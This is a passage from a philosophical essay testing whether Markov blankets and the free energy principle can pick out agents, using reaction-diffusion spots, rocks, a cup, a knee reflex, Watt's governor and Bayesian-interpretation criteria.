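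The simulation also helps settle an earlier dispute. Aguilera and colleagues had found leaky blankets in systems of six variables and warned that larger systems might behave differently. Heins and Da Costa, replying to related work, asked for checks in realistic models whose parts interact only locally. Pearson's simulation has about two million variables, and chemicals move through it only by diffusion.

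### How the spots form

The Gray–Scott model follows two chemicals, a substrate U and an activator V, as they react and spread over a flat surface. When one molecule of U meets two of V, the reaction turns the U into a third V. With u and v for the concentrations at a point, the equations are

∂u/∂t = Dᵤ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)
∂v/∂t = Dᵥ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The first term on the right-hand side of each equation is diffusion, which moves a chemical from where it is concentrated to where it is scarce. U diffuses twice as fast as V. The term uv² is the reaction, which removes U and adds V at the same rate. The term F(1 − u) supplies fresh U, pushing u back towards 1, and the last term removes V. Neither equation contains any randomness.

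V makes more of itself but uses up the U it needs. Pearson first described the resulting spots in 1993, in *Complex Patterns in a Simple System*. A spot of V lasts only while the concentrations fall off steeply enough around it. Once it grows past a critical size, the gradient can't sustain the centre, which fades and leaves two spots. Crowded spots fade together, and the spots at the edge of the hole they leave later fill it. The spots and the gradients sustain each other, without anyone imposing the gradients from outside. A spot is therefore a better candidate for an individual than a block of gas.

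### What stands for inside, outside and blanket

Pearson outlined the spots in four steps. An algorithm chose a cutoff for v that divided each snapshot into spot and background. Each peak of v at least 24 pixels from any other then marked one spot. To separate touching spots, the procedure turned v upside down so that each spot became a bowl, filled all the bowls at the same rate as if with water, and drew a line wherever water from two of them met. Finally, it merged touching pieces that overlapped too much to be separate spots. The outlined spots have a radius of about 21 pixels. Unlike Friston's rule of taking the eight best-connected particles, this procedure doesn't fix the number of things in advance.

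The inside is the average of v over a spot's core, and the outside is the average of v over a ring 24 pixels wide just beyond the outline. For the blanket, Pearson used the net flux of each chemical across the outline, which is the amount diffusing out minus the amount diffusing in.

In every observation U flowed in and V flowed out. Diffusion makes these directions nearly inevitable, because the outline encloses a region rich in V and poor in U. The two flows look a little like Friston's sensory and active states, but his scheme requires influence to run one way, and each flux here depends on concentrations on both sides of the outline.

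### What conditioning on the flux did

One long run gave 96,315 observations, each of one spot in one snapshot. Spots with a higher concentration inside tended to have a lower concentration outside, with a correlation of −0.24. Controlling for the flux, which Pearson combined into one number for this test, changed the correlation to −0.19. The squared correlation, which measures shared variance, fell by about 38%. Another 2,500 simulations gave reductions of 38% to 40%, well short of the near-complete reduction that a blanket requires.

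Correlation detects only linear relationships, so Pearson also estimated the conditional mutual information. The last column below gives the correlation at which two normally distributed variables would share the same amount of information.

| What one already knows | Information shared by inside and outside | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats | 0.37 |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 nats | 0.48 |
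| Concentration of both chemicals at the boundary | 0.061 nats | 0.34 |

The inside predicts the outside better once the flux is known. The dependence between them rises by 73%, and it rose in all 20 random subsamples that Pearson drew. He also sorted 566,689 observations from another set of runs into 20 groups, each containing observations with similar flux. If the flux screened off the inside from the outside, the dependence within each group would be close to zero, but in 17 of the groups it was greater than in the whole population.

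Pearson tested whether crowding, fluctuations that affect a whole snapshot, or lasting differences between spots could explain the result, and none did. When he outlined the spots by a fixed cutoff instead, conditioning on flux again raised the dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats. The exception was a subset of touching pairs that he had to separate by an extra step, where conditioning on flux removed more than half of an already small dependence.

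### Why a fixed flux couples the two sides

The flux across a boundary depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides, so it is a joint effect of inside and outside. Judea Pearl, Madelyn Glymour and Nicholas Jewell call such an effect a *collider* in *Causal Inference in Statistics*. Knowing the flux makes the two sides statistically dependent, just as knowing that the car failed to start made the empty tank and the flat battery dependent.

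A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the concentration on each side of a boundary is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other side, and the flux is the inside value minus the outside value.

- If the flux is 0, both values are 0 or both are 1. Someone who learns the inside value then knows the outside value exactly, which is worth 1 bit.
- If the flux is 1 or −1, it already fixes both values, so there is nothing left to learn.

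A flux of 0 occurs half the time, so the conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits, or about 0.35 nats. Without conditioning on the flux, the mutual information is zero, so the conditioning creates the dependence between the two sides.

The two sides of a real spot's boundary are already related, and *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* states that conditioning on a common effect then changes the strength of the association. This may also explain why the correlation shrank while the mutual information grew. When the difference between the two sides is fixed, a higher value on one side goes with a higher value on the other. Among the spots, a high value inside normally goes with a low value outside, so these tendencies partly cancel in a correlation. This cancellation could account for some of the apparent 38% screening.

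The boundary's concentration is a fairer candidate, because it is a state of the system through which one side can affect the other. Conditioning on it reduces the dependence by only about a fifth. Pearson still kept the flux as the main test. Switching to whichever variable gave the best result would have invited the objection, discussed below, that one can impose a blanket on almost anything after the fact.

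### Thick bands, with and without a spot

A thicker boundary might screen the inside from the outside even if a thin one doesn't. Pearson first conditioned on the flux and on the substrate in seven rings around each spot, and the dependence fell from 0.134 to 0.001 nats. This drop does not show that the rings are a good blanket, because they lay inside the region whose average defined the outside, so he had in effect conditioned on the outside itself. Conditioning on a noisy copy of the outside variable reduced the dependence nearly as much.

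For the next test he separated the blanket from the outside. The blanket was now the flux plus a band of the surrounding field, summarised by three averages of u and three of v. The outside was a ring 24 pixels wide beyond the band. He then repeated this for disks of the same size where there was no spot. The table gives the dependence that remained, in nats. Values slightly below zero are estimation noise.

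| Width of band | Around a spot | Around an empty disk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels (flux only) | 0.173 | 0.217 |
| 8 pixels | 0.092 | 0.018 |
| 16 pixels | 0.032 | −0.008 |
| 24 pixels | 0.000 | −0.006 |
| 40 pixels | 0.004 | −0.006 |

A band about as thick as a spot's radius screens the spot from everything Pearson measured beyond the band, which fits the expectation that blankets exist wherever interactions are local. But the empty disks have blankets too, and theirs need to be only 16 pixels thick. As with the blocks of gas, the screening comes from the medium and doesn't require anything organised in the middle.

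This also counts against using a blanket index to pick out organised things, because in this comparison the spots are mostly screened less well than the empty disks. With a band of 8 pixels, the dependence across a spot's blanket is about five times that across an empty disk's. When only the flux is known, the empty disk has the greater dependence, but neither region is close to being screened, and the collider effect complicates the comparison. An index that scored regions higher for better screening at 8 or 16 pixels would rank the empty disks above the spots.

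The ring that stands for the outside moves further away as the band widens, so part of the decline in both columns probably comes from distance alone. The disk figures come from a single subsample of 8,000 observations, while the spot figures are averages over three, so the small differences near zero are meaningless. But the gap of 0.074 nats at 8 pixels is far larger than the scatter between subsamples in Pearson's main test.

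Pearson attributes only the extra 8 pixels of the dependence to the spots themselves. A plausible explanation is that a spot uses up the substrate around it and loses activator to its surroundings, so the nearby field partly reflects the spot's condition. If so, a spot is statistically distinctive because its influence extends further, which is nearly the opposite of being well screened.

### A free energy that follows the life cycle

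Friston's theory attaches a quantity called variational free energy to anything with a suitable blanket. Pearson computed one for the spots anyway, to see whether a well-behaved free energy would be evidence of inference. The formula is

𝓕 = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E_q[log p(o | s)]

Here o is an observation and s is the hidden state that supposedly caused it. The prior p(s) gives the probability of each hidden state before the observation, and q(s) is the belief about s. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, so the first term grows as the belief departs from the prior. The second term, an average over q, is large when q gives high probability to hidden states that make the observation improbable.

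To apply this to a spot, Pearson treated the flux as the observation and the concentration outside as the hidden state. He obtained the "belief" by fitting a line that predicts the outside from the inside, and he fitted the other distributions to the same kind of data. Averaged over 689 divisions, the result rises as a spot approaches division and drops when it divides. On a graph, the rise could easily be mistaken for a spot's growing uncertainty about its surroundings.

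But with these bell-curve distributions, the formula can be rearranged exactly as

𝓕 = −log p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o))

The last term is the distance between the fitted belief and the correct belief given the flux. Its median is 0.01 nats. Almost all the variation in free energy comes from −log p(o), which is high when a spot's flux is unusual for the population. Spots about to divide have an unusual flux, so their free energy is high.

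Pearson also computed a cruder number, the average squared difference between a spot's concentration profile and the average profile of all spots, which involves no beliefs, observations or hidden states. It more than doubles before division, falls to less than a third of its peak at division, and then rises again. This measure of unusual shape behaves much like the free energy, and across individual observations the two have a correlation of 0.86, or 0.71 after a flexible adjustment for size.

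More basically, Pearson could have calculated the free energy in the same way even if the spots inferred nothing. The model's two equations contain no term for the average inside, the average outside or the flux. Pearson supplied the belief by fitting it to the data, and some version of a flexible enough model will fit almost any smooth system. Good behaviour in the fitted quantity is weak evidence for inference when it would have occurred without inference too.

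### What a defender can still maintain

A defender can accept all of this and say that the spots have thick blankets. *On Bayesian Mechanics* already allows approximate blankets and treats a blanket as a boundary among a system's possible states, which needn't coincide with a boundary in physical space. Pearson agrees that the thick band screens approximately, and he doesn't claim that the spots lack every kind of blanket. A blanket may therefore still be necessary for being a thing, but the disks show that such a band can't be used to tell a spot from a gap in this system.

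The thin boundary might also have screened much better if Pearson had used the concentration at every point along the outline instead of reducing the boundary to a few numbers. He reduced the inside and the outside to one average each, too, but for a fixed outline and blanket, this can hide some of the dependence and can't create any, so using the full fields would only strengthen the finding. The outlines themselves depend on v, which could also introduce some dependence.

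Time is a more serious limitation, because each observation covers a single instant. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) both define a thing's boundary by whole histories, and the second also takes the starting states as known. Pearson's test doesn't apply to such path blankets, but they are as easy to find here as they were in the grid. Because the equations are local and contain no noise, the starting concentrations inside any fixed outline and the later concentrations along it determine everything that happens inside, whether the outline surrounds a spot or a gap.

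The lack of noise is itself a limitation, because Friston's construction assumes random fluctuations. The variation in Pearson's data comes from chaos, and he can't prove that one long run samples the steady state the theory refers to. He also tested only one setting of the supply and removal rates. The 1993 paper describes twelve kinds of pattern at different settings, including spots that eventually stop changing, and some of these might give different results.

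Finally, Friston and colleagues say that the free energy principle isn't falsifiable because it is mathematics. On this view, Pearson's measurements could show only whether the principle applies to the spots. That is a fair description of a mathematical result. But a claim that living things in particular have a special kind of blanket is empirical, and measurements like these can count against it.

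Friston suggested in 2013 that such a blanket would change slowly. A spot typically moves only about 3% of its radius in the time the background takes to settle. The flux across its outline changes more slowly than its inside, though not clearly more slowly than its outside. Spots that eventually divide typically last about 1,265 units of simulated time, and those that fade typically last about 555. A disk drawn in a gap marks nothing that anyone could follow for that long, so a defender might reasonably require that a blanket persist.

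## A rock: persistence and the demand for active states

Rocks outlast spots and animals. Some are billions of years old, and a pebble's surface barely changes in a human lifetime. Defining an agent as a thing whose blanket persists would exclude a disk drawn in a gap between spots, but it would also make a pebble a better agent than a person.

One possible repair is to measure how much information crosses the boundary. A rock seems cut off from its surroundings, whereas an animal keeps taking information in and sending it out. An agent could then be anything whose exchange of information falls between a lower limit that excludes rocks and an upper limit that excludes pure noise. But nothing about agency determines what those limits should be. Sharp limits also suit people poorly, because people exchange so much information with their families, companies and countries that these groups can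 look like larger agents with people as their parts. It also isn't clear that a rock would fall below the lower limit. A stone's temperature follows the air's closely while a bird's hardly changes, so by that variable the bird is more closed than the stone.

### Left alone, or struck with a hammer

The natural reply is that a rock's blanket lasts only until something like a hammer breaks it, while an animal may dodge a blow or recover from the injury. *“Feature Detection” vs. “Predictive Coding” Models of Plant Behavior* recounts a similar contrast that Friston and the neuroscientist Klaas Stephan drew between a bird and a snowflake. Both can exist only within a certain range of states. The snowflake melts if it gets too warm, but the bird acts on its surroundings to stay within its range.

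This reply changes the meaning of persistence from lasting when left alone to lasting under disturbance. An animal does badly in the first sense, since it dies within minutes in a sealed box without air, but it isn't obviously better than a rock in the second sense either. A rock survives an hour in boiling water and a century on the seabed. *Mortal Computation* (2023) contrasts a cell, which maintains its membrane, with a campfire, which a downpour puts out, but the same downpour does nothing to a rock. Whether the animal or the rock lasts longer depends on which disturbances we try, and I would not expect a fair sample to favour the animal.

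*Resilience and active inference* offers a more specific standard, the tendency to return to characteristic states. This explains why healing seems important, since cut skin closes while a chipped rock stays chipped. But a rock warmed by the sun also returns to its usual temperature at night, and a marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back down. *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter* (2025) adds energy to the standard, describing living beings as what persists in a complex system fed by an energy inflow. This excludes the rock, which needs no energy supply, but it doesn't exclude the campfire.

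A better measure would compare how long a boundary lasts with and without the thing's own activity. An animal's skin starts to decay soon after the animal dies, whereas a rock doesn't depend on any internal activity to last. The animal therefore scores high, and the rock scores close to zero, however old it gets. Friston ran a version of this test in his soup, and the cluster passed, because it fell apart when he blocked its signals. So the measure doesn't isolate agents, but it does locate the difference between rock and animal in what they do, which Friston's scheme already represents as active states.

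### Friston's kinds of particle

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and six colleagues classify "particles", their word for anything that has a blanket. Let η stand for the outside, s for the sensory states, a for the active states and μ for the inside. The scheme permits these influences:

dη/dt = f₁(η, s, a) + noise
ds/dt = f₂(η, s, a) + noise
da/dt = f₃(s, a, μ) + noise
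dμ/dt = f₄(s, a, μ) + noise

Three distinctions then sort the particles.

| What one asks | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have active states? | Active | Inert |
| Do random fluctuations matter to its motion? | Dissipative | Conservative |
| Can its active states directly influence its inside? | Ordinary | Strange |

Strange particles are the paper's candidates for agency. In an ordinary particle, the inside can respond directly to the active states, so the theory treats it as a belief about the outside given both parts of the blanket, p(η | s, a). In a strange particle, a drops out of the last equation, so the inside depends on the active states only through their effects on the sensory states, much as a brain learns what an arm is doing from receptors in the muscles and skin. The theory therefore treats the inside as a belief about both the outside and the particle's own actions,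 p(η, a | s). In this sense, a strange particle looks as if it infers what it is doing. Pagnoni (2023), in *An exciting path ahead*, goes further and equates strange particles with sentient beings, whose beliefs about the consequences of their actions give them a sense of self.

The missing influence isn't enough by itself. The inside still drives the active states, so any noise in the inside would leave traces in them that the sensory history doesn't contain. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's definition therefore also requires noise in the blanket and the inside to be negligible. If that means no noise at all, the sensory history and the starting states fix everything the particle does. Oddly, the particle can then be uncertain about its own actions only if the starting states are unknown.

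The wiring is also easy to build. In a simple thermostat, a thermometer moves a switch, the switch turns a heater on or off, and the heater warms the room. The heater has no direct effect on the switch, so an idealised thermostat has the wiring of a strange particle, although the typology paper credits a thermostat with only weak sentience. Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024), in *From Physics to Sentience*, object that the typology paper uses "autonomy" and "agency" interchangeably. They want to separate systems driven by meaningful internal dynamics from those that can plan towards goals they explicitly represent. A system can have the wiring of a strange particle without having a plan or a goal.

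### Panpsychism and the place of a stone

Friston and his co-authors say that their definition of active particles rules out panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind or something like one. If having a mind requires acting, then inert particles, which have no active states, have no mind. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* had already rejected panpsychism for a different reason, as a form of dualism. But it allowed that the theory could accommodate panprotopsychism, the view that the basic constituents of the world have precursors of consciousness.

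How much the typology excludes depends on what counts as inert. Its example is the interior of a black hole, and it doesn't mention stones. *On Bayesian Mechanics*, which shares some authors with the typology, describes stones as "inert structures at equilibrium" on a suitable timescale. But it still applies the free energy principle to them, and credits rocks with "a kind of weak coherence" and some monitoring of their internal states. It concludes that the principle cannot separate living things from non-living ones. This retreats from the claim, illustrated by the bird and the snowflake, that acting to avoid damaging changes defines biological systems.

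*On Bayesian Mechanics* welcomes the result, on the grounds that a principled line between the living and the non-living would imply an *élan vital*, a special force that only living things have. That doesn't follow. A whirlpool differs from still water in how the water moves, but the same physics explains both.

A later definition further weakens the case against panpsychism. Da Costa and Sandved-Smith (2024), in *Towards a Bayesian mechanics of metacognitive particles*, call a particle metacognitive if it has beliefs about its own beliefs, and classify every other particle as cognitive, since it has beliefs about the world. They define a belief about the world by pairing the probabilities of outside histories, given the blanket's history, with the most likely inside history. This definition works just as well for a blanket with no active states, so an inert particle would also be cognitive,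 which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its inertness keeps it from having a mind. Sheikhbahaee and colleagues likewise warn that speaking of sentient particles suggests the panpsychism that those who proposed the typology renounce. A defender can consistently answer that these are only as-if beliefs and imply no mind, but then it is the as-if reading that avoids panpsychism, and the definition of active particles adds little.

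### Does a warm rock act on the air?

On a cool evening after a sunny day, a rock's core warms its surface and the surface warms the air. The inside therefore affects the outside through the blanket, which seems to be the role of active states.

Whether the rock has active states depends on how we define its surface. If the surface is a single layer touching both the core and the air, both influence it directly. The layer is then neither sensory nor active, so the rock doesn't fit the scheme.

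If we draw two layers instead, the outer one is sensory and the inner one active, like the two rings around a block of the grid. The rock is now an active particle rather than an inert one. It isn't strange, because the inner layer acts directly on the core.

We could block this by requiring active states to influence the outside directly, since the rock's inner layer never touches the air. But a muscle doesn't usually touch the outside world either. It moves the skin, which is full of sensory receptors, and the skin moves the cup. So the requirement could rule out an animal's active states as well as the rock's.

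Whether a stone counts as active also depends on the timescale at which it is measured. Heat spreads through rock with a diffusivity κ of roughly 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. If the surface of a round stone of radius R stays at a constant temperature, the slowest-fading temperature difference inside it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every R²/(π²κ) seconds. For a radius of 10 centimetres, this time is about 17 minutes. Someone who measures the stone every minute will find that the core's warmth helps to predict the surface's next temperature. Someone who measures it once a day will find no trace of yesterday's warmth, and could reasonably treat the stone as inert. For a boulder with a radius of 5 metres, the time is about a month, so the boulder would count as active even when measured daily.

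Calling the rock an equilibrium structure doesn't settle the matter. When the rock and the air are at the same temperature, no net heat flows between them, but small fluctuations still pass in both directions, and the layers' influences on one another are as strong as before.

When people deny that a rock acts, they probably mean something closer to its lacking modulation, the requirement that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed. A rock's core can send heat outwards, but it has almost no control over how easily the heat escapes. A cold bird can slow its heat loss by fluffing up its feathers. In the equations, the rock's temperature changes the heat flow, whereas the bird also changes the coefficient that determines the flow. The division into sensory and active states is based on which variables influence which, so it doesn't capture this difference.

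### A cup and the hand that holds it

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) uses the distinction between inert and active things to separate a cup from its user. The paper proposes that designers infer what type of object to make from physical data and functional requirements, instead of deciding in advance to make a cup. It treats the cup's surface as a Markov blanket, but says the blankets of cup and user are "ontologically different kinds of boundary".

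This is because the cup has "no active states". Heat conduction, mechanical equilibrium and the response of its material govern everything it does. A hand has sensory states (such as skin temperature and signals from pressure receptors), active states (such as grip force and finger position), and internal states that encode expectations about what it will touch. Any such model for the cup belongs to its designer, and the cup, unlike its user, does not try to avoid surprise.

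Possati's equations don't support the claim about active states. They update the environment, the blanket and the interior with a matrix that sets only the direct links between environment and interior to zero, so the interior can still affect the blanket, and the blanket can still affect the environment. Possati uses the strengths of the links to tell whether the object mainly receives energy from the interior or gives it off to the environment. Possati never divides the cup's blanket into sensory and active parts, so its lack of active states is a stipulation. Physical law doesn't distinguish the cup from its user either, because a hand obeys it too, and Possati describes cup and user with dynamics of the same form.

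The simulations suggest a better reason for treating the cup differently, because in them, at least, its boundary depends on what somebody wants the cup for, like the boundary of the "workplace" that Barandiaran and colleagues described. Possati divided a cup into 30 points and generated almost the same data at every point, so that the data favoured no particular boundary. The algorithm assigned six points to the blanket in all five runs when given the requirements for an espresso cup, and three when given those for a travel mug. In another simulation, Possati raised the desired temperature of the outer surface in small steps. The blanket had two points until the target reached 80°C, then jumped to 11.

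If a hand's boundary stayed the same whatever the observer wanted, that would be a real difference between the hand's blanket and the cup's. Possati doesn't test this. The simulated users are bell curves of preferred contact, centred on surface temperatures of 34, 47 and 62°C, and they don't grip or move. Possati proposes applying the detection method to recordings of grip force, skin temperature and muscle activity. Running it on them under several sets of requirements would show whether the hand's boundary stays the same when the cup's changes.

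## A knee-jerk reflex and a steam-engine governor: the demand for inference

Possati credited the hand, but not the cup, with internal states that encode expectations. A defender of blankets can build on that difference and define an agent as something whose internal states infer what is outside it. The free energy principle makes this demand precise by requiring that, for each state of the blanket, the most likely internal state encode a probability distribution over external states. A system that meets this condition looks as if it has beliefs about its surroundings. This is an *as-if description*, which fits a system's behaviour without implying that the system carries out any inference.

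### What a stone's core encodes

Da Costa and colleagues work out the condition for variables with a joint bell-curve distribution, where the likeliest value is also the average. Let E[m | b] be the average internal state when the blanket has value b, and E[e | b] the average external state. The inside encodes the outside if some function σ satisfies

E[e | b] = σ(E[m | b])

for every b. They call σ a synchronisation map. It exists unless two blanket values go with the same expected inside but different expected outsides.

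The reciprocally coupled trio from the discussion of gas meets this condition. Here m can be the temperature of a stone's core, b that of its surface and e that of the surrounding air, each measured as a difference from its long-run average. When the surface has value b, the expected temperatures of the air and the core are both 0.5b, each with a variance of 0.5, so σ maps each value to itself. When the core is at its expected value, one can read it as a belief that the air is at the same value, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the air encodes the core equally well.

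When outside, blanket and inside are one variable each, any direct statistical link between inside and blanket is enough, however weak. If the core's link to the surface were a hundredth as strong, the core's expected value would be only 0.005b, but a map that multiplied it by 100 would still recover the expected air temperature exactly.

The condition can fail when the blanket is more detailed than the inside. Suppose we measure the surface on its windward and leeward sides, the air touches only the windward side, and the core responds equally to both. Warming either side then has the same effect on the expected core but not on the expected air, so no map exists. Measuring the core at two points, one nearer each side, restores the map. Da Costa and colleagues show that if the link strengths are random and the inside has at least as many variables as the blanket, a map exists with probability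 1. Whether the stone meets the condition therefore depends largely on how many temperatures we record in its core and on its surface.

"Encodes" is also too strong a word for the condition, because σ applies to the expected core temperature, not the actual one, which fluctuates. The table compares ways of guessing the air temperature in the trio.

| Guess for the air temperature | Mean squared error |
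|---|---|
| Its long-run average, every time | 0.75 |
| The core's actual value, as σ suggests | 1.00 |
| One third of the core's actual value | 0.67 |
| Half the surface's value | 0.50 |

Using σ to estimate the air temperature from the core's actual state would be less accurate than ignoring the core. A defender can reply that averaging over a brain's many neurons brings its actual internal state close to the expected one. That may be true, but a stone also has many atoms to average over.

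### The hammer in the patient's blanket

A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, by a command from the brain's cortex to the same neurons. Bruineberg and colleagues draw this as a small network:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons → kick
patient's intention → cortical command → spinal neurons
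someone else moving the leg → kick

If the cortical command is the inside, then by Pearl's rule its blanket contains its parent (the patient's intention), its child (the spinal neurons) and the child's other parent (the hammer). Without the hammer, the blanket would not screen off the command, as with the empty tank and the flat battery. If only a tap or a command can make the neurons fire, and they fired without a tap, there must have been a command. The hammer therefore helps predict the command, but it isn't part of the patient's boundary.

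The same problem appears one step later if we place the spinal neurons inside the patient and treat the kick as the active state. Someone else moving the leg can also produce the kick, so that person's action joins the blanket. Whenever an outside event and an inside event can cause the same effect, Pearl's rule puts the outside event in the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues note that much of the literature on agents' blankets overlooks these other parents. Some papers describe sensory states simply as the causes of internal states, which excludes the hammer because it has no influence on the command.

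If the spinal neurons are the internal states, the hammer is a sensory state and the doctor's intention is an external one. Bruineberg and colleagues ask whether the neurons then infer the doctor's intention. Read strictly, the inference condition makes the answer depend on whether the patient might send commands to the neurons. If so, a tap without a command and a command without a tap both make firing the most likely spinal state, but they point to different intentions on the doctor's part, so no map exists from spinal states to intentions. But if the patient relaxes and sends no commands, firing encodes the doctor's intention to test the reflex. On this reading, a patient can turn spinal neurons into an inferring agent by relaxing, which is hard to believe.

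Some defenders avoid this by giving up the literal reading. A state can "sense" another just as a physicist might say an electron "observes" a proton, meaning only that one affects the other. Bruineberg and colleagues think this looser reading makes the scheme so widely applicable that we may no longer learn anything interesting about cognition from it.

### Watt's governor as an agent

James Watt's centrifugal governor is a harder case than a stone or a reflex, because it does more to control its surroundings. Two heavy balls hang on arms from a spindle geared to a steam engine's flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens. In the 1990s Tim van Gelder made the governor a standard example of a system that controls something well without representing or computing anything.

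Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, described it in terms of *active inference*, the part of Friston's theory in which a system reduces its prediction errors both by revising its estimates and by acting. Let ψ be the angle of the arms, ω the speed of the flywheel, I its inertia, G the load on the engine and k a constant. The engine obeys

I dω/dt = k cos ψ − G

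The speed is steady when the arms are at an angle ψ₀ with cos ψ₀ = G/k. Close to that angle, the equation becomes

dω/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀)

Baltieri and colleagues then recovered this equation from a model that they attributed to the governor:

ψ = x + z
dx/dt = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

In this model, the arm angle is a noisy reading of a hidden quantity x, which returns to ψ₀ at rate α. The terms z and w are noise. If μ is the governor's estimate of x and μ′ its estimate of how fast x is changing, the free energy is, up to a constant,

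F = ½[π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²]

The weights π_z and π_w are larger when the corresponding noise is smaller. Lowering F by changing μ counts as perception, and lowering it by changing ψ counts as action.

Two assumptions complete the derivation. The first is that α is very large, which keeps the estimate μ at ψ₀ whatever the actual arm angle. Action a then changes at the rate −π_z(∂ψ/∂a)(ψ − ψ₀), where ∂ψ/∂a is the effect of action on the arm angle. The second assumption sets π_z to k/I and ∂ψ/∂a to sin ψ₀, which yields exactly the engine equation. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this value of ∂ψ/∂a for convenience and that regulation requires only a positive value.

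They conclude that the model is a tool for an observer and not something the governor contains. Looking for it inside the machine would be a category mistake, because z, w and α express an observer's uncertainty and assumptions. They add that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as the environment it controls. They still value active inference as a common mathematical language for control theory, psychology and neuroscience, but doubt that it can explain much about cognition if virtually any system fits it.

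The details of the derivation support this caution. It reproduces the equation for the engine's speed, but the motion of the arms still comes from ordinary mechanics. The estimate μ, which was supposed to be the governor's belief, becomes a constant and drops out. The derivation contains no Markov blanket, and Friston's scheme would have trouble supplying a useful one. The engine's speed directly affects how fast the arms swing, so their velocity is a sensory state. Their velocity changes their angle, and the angle controls the valve, so the angle is an active state. That leaves no variable in these equations to be an internal state.

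A defender might accept the governor as a very simple agent. It meets one of Barandiaran and colleagues' requirements better than a warm rock does, because it changes the conditions under which the engine runs by moving the valve. But the speed it maintains is right only for the people who use the engine, and describing the governor in terms of inference doesn't give it a norm of its own.

### An exact equivalence and what it buys

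Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *The Markov Blanket Trick*. They argue that the free energy principle extends Bayesian inference to every domain by describing things in terms of Markov blankets. They also argue that active inference assumes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. The governor illustrates this second complaint, because the derivation starts from the arm angle at which the engine already runs steadily.

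In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston says that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence, which can be exact at a suitable scale, and he doesn't regard the phrase as an admission of weakness. For an astronomer, the moon moves exactly as a sphere with only a position and a velocity would, and its craters matter only to someone who wants to land there. He argues that inference can likewise be an exact description of the activity of large groups of neurons.

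Even an exact match may not identify an agent. Baltieri and colleagues' inferential description of the governor also matches the simplified engine equation exactly. Describing the moon as a sphere is useful because it leaves out almost everything about the moon and still predicts its orbit. The inferential description of the governor instead adds an estimate, two noise terms and a rate of return to an equation that worked without them, with values chosen so that they make no difference. For a brain, where nobody has a short mechanical equation to start from, an inferential description may well save a lot of work. That would be a good reason to use it for brains and not for governors, but it would have nothing to do with blankets.

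### Beliefs that must follow Bayes' rule

A stricter condition requires the attributed beliefs to change correctly with each new piece of evidence. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider a machine whose state changes, perhaps randomly, when it receives an input. An observer assigns each state a belief about some hidden variable, along with a model of how that variable produces the inputs. This interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input takes the machine from one state to another, the new state's belief is the one Bayes' rule gives from the old state's belief and that input. The condition doesn't apply to inputs that are impossible under the model.

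One example from Virgo and colleagues is a machine that records only how many more heads than tails it has received. We can read it as inferring which of two coins is producing the tosses, one landing heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the two coins are equally likely at the start, a count of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.69 for the first coin, and each further toss changes the count and the probability together. But the same machine also fits coins that land heads 70% and 30% of the time, and then a count of 2 corresponds to about 0.84. Nothing in the machine's dynamics favours either reading. They accept this, and add that the beliefs may be consistent but wrong about the world.

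This test is harder for a stone to pass. If a machine has finitely many states and any input can take it from any state to any other, all its states must be assigned the same belief. This is because Bayes' rule gives one updated belief for each old state and input, and every state that could follow must be assigned that belief. If the possible temperatures of the stone's core are divided into finitely many steps, random jostling can take it from any step to any other, so only this trivial reading remains. But a cell's chemistry is noisy too, and a test that excludes the cell for the same reason is too strict. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, and these might be less strict.

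An idealised governor without noise passes the test too easily. If the hidden variable is a quantity that responds to the engine's speed exactly as the arms do, the position of the arms always corresponds to certainty about that quantity, and their movement is always consistent with Bayes' rule. The same construction works for any machine that involves no randomness. If noise makes every transition possible, a governor described by finitely many states is in the same position as the stone. The test doesn't use a Markov blanket in either case, only the machine's states, its inputs and how it changes. It doesn't require a steady state or conditional independence, but someone must decide beforehand what counts as the machine.

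Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals by requiring the system's actions to be the best ones given the beliefs attributed to it. This comes closer to a test of agency, but an observer can always make the governor pass by choosing a goal that every action serves equally well. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) drops internal states and interprets only outward behaviour, so a Markov blanket has an even smaller role in the interpretation.

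### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

All these readings concern what a system does in its actual circumstances. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, also consider what it would do in others. They define agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

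Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left 30%. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, or so that the mouse usually slips, choosing left becomes better, and a mouse that has learned of the change will switch.

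Further interventions show what the switching is for. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, it has no reason to respond to the cheese's location, which marks the choice as a decision. The mouse also has no reason to respond to the ice once its position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, which shows that it values its position only as a means to the cheese.

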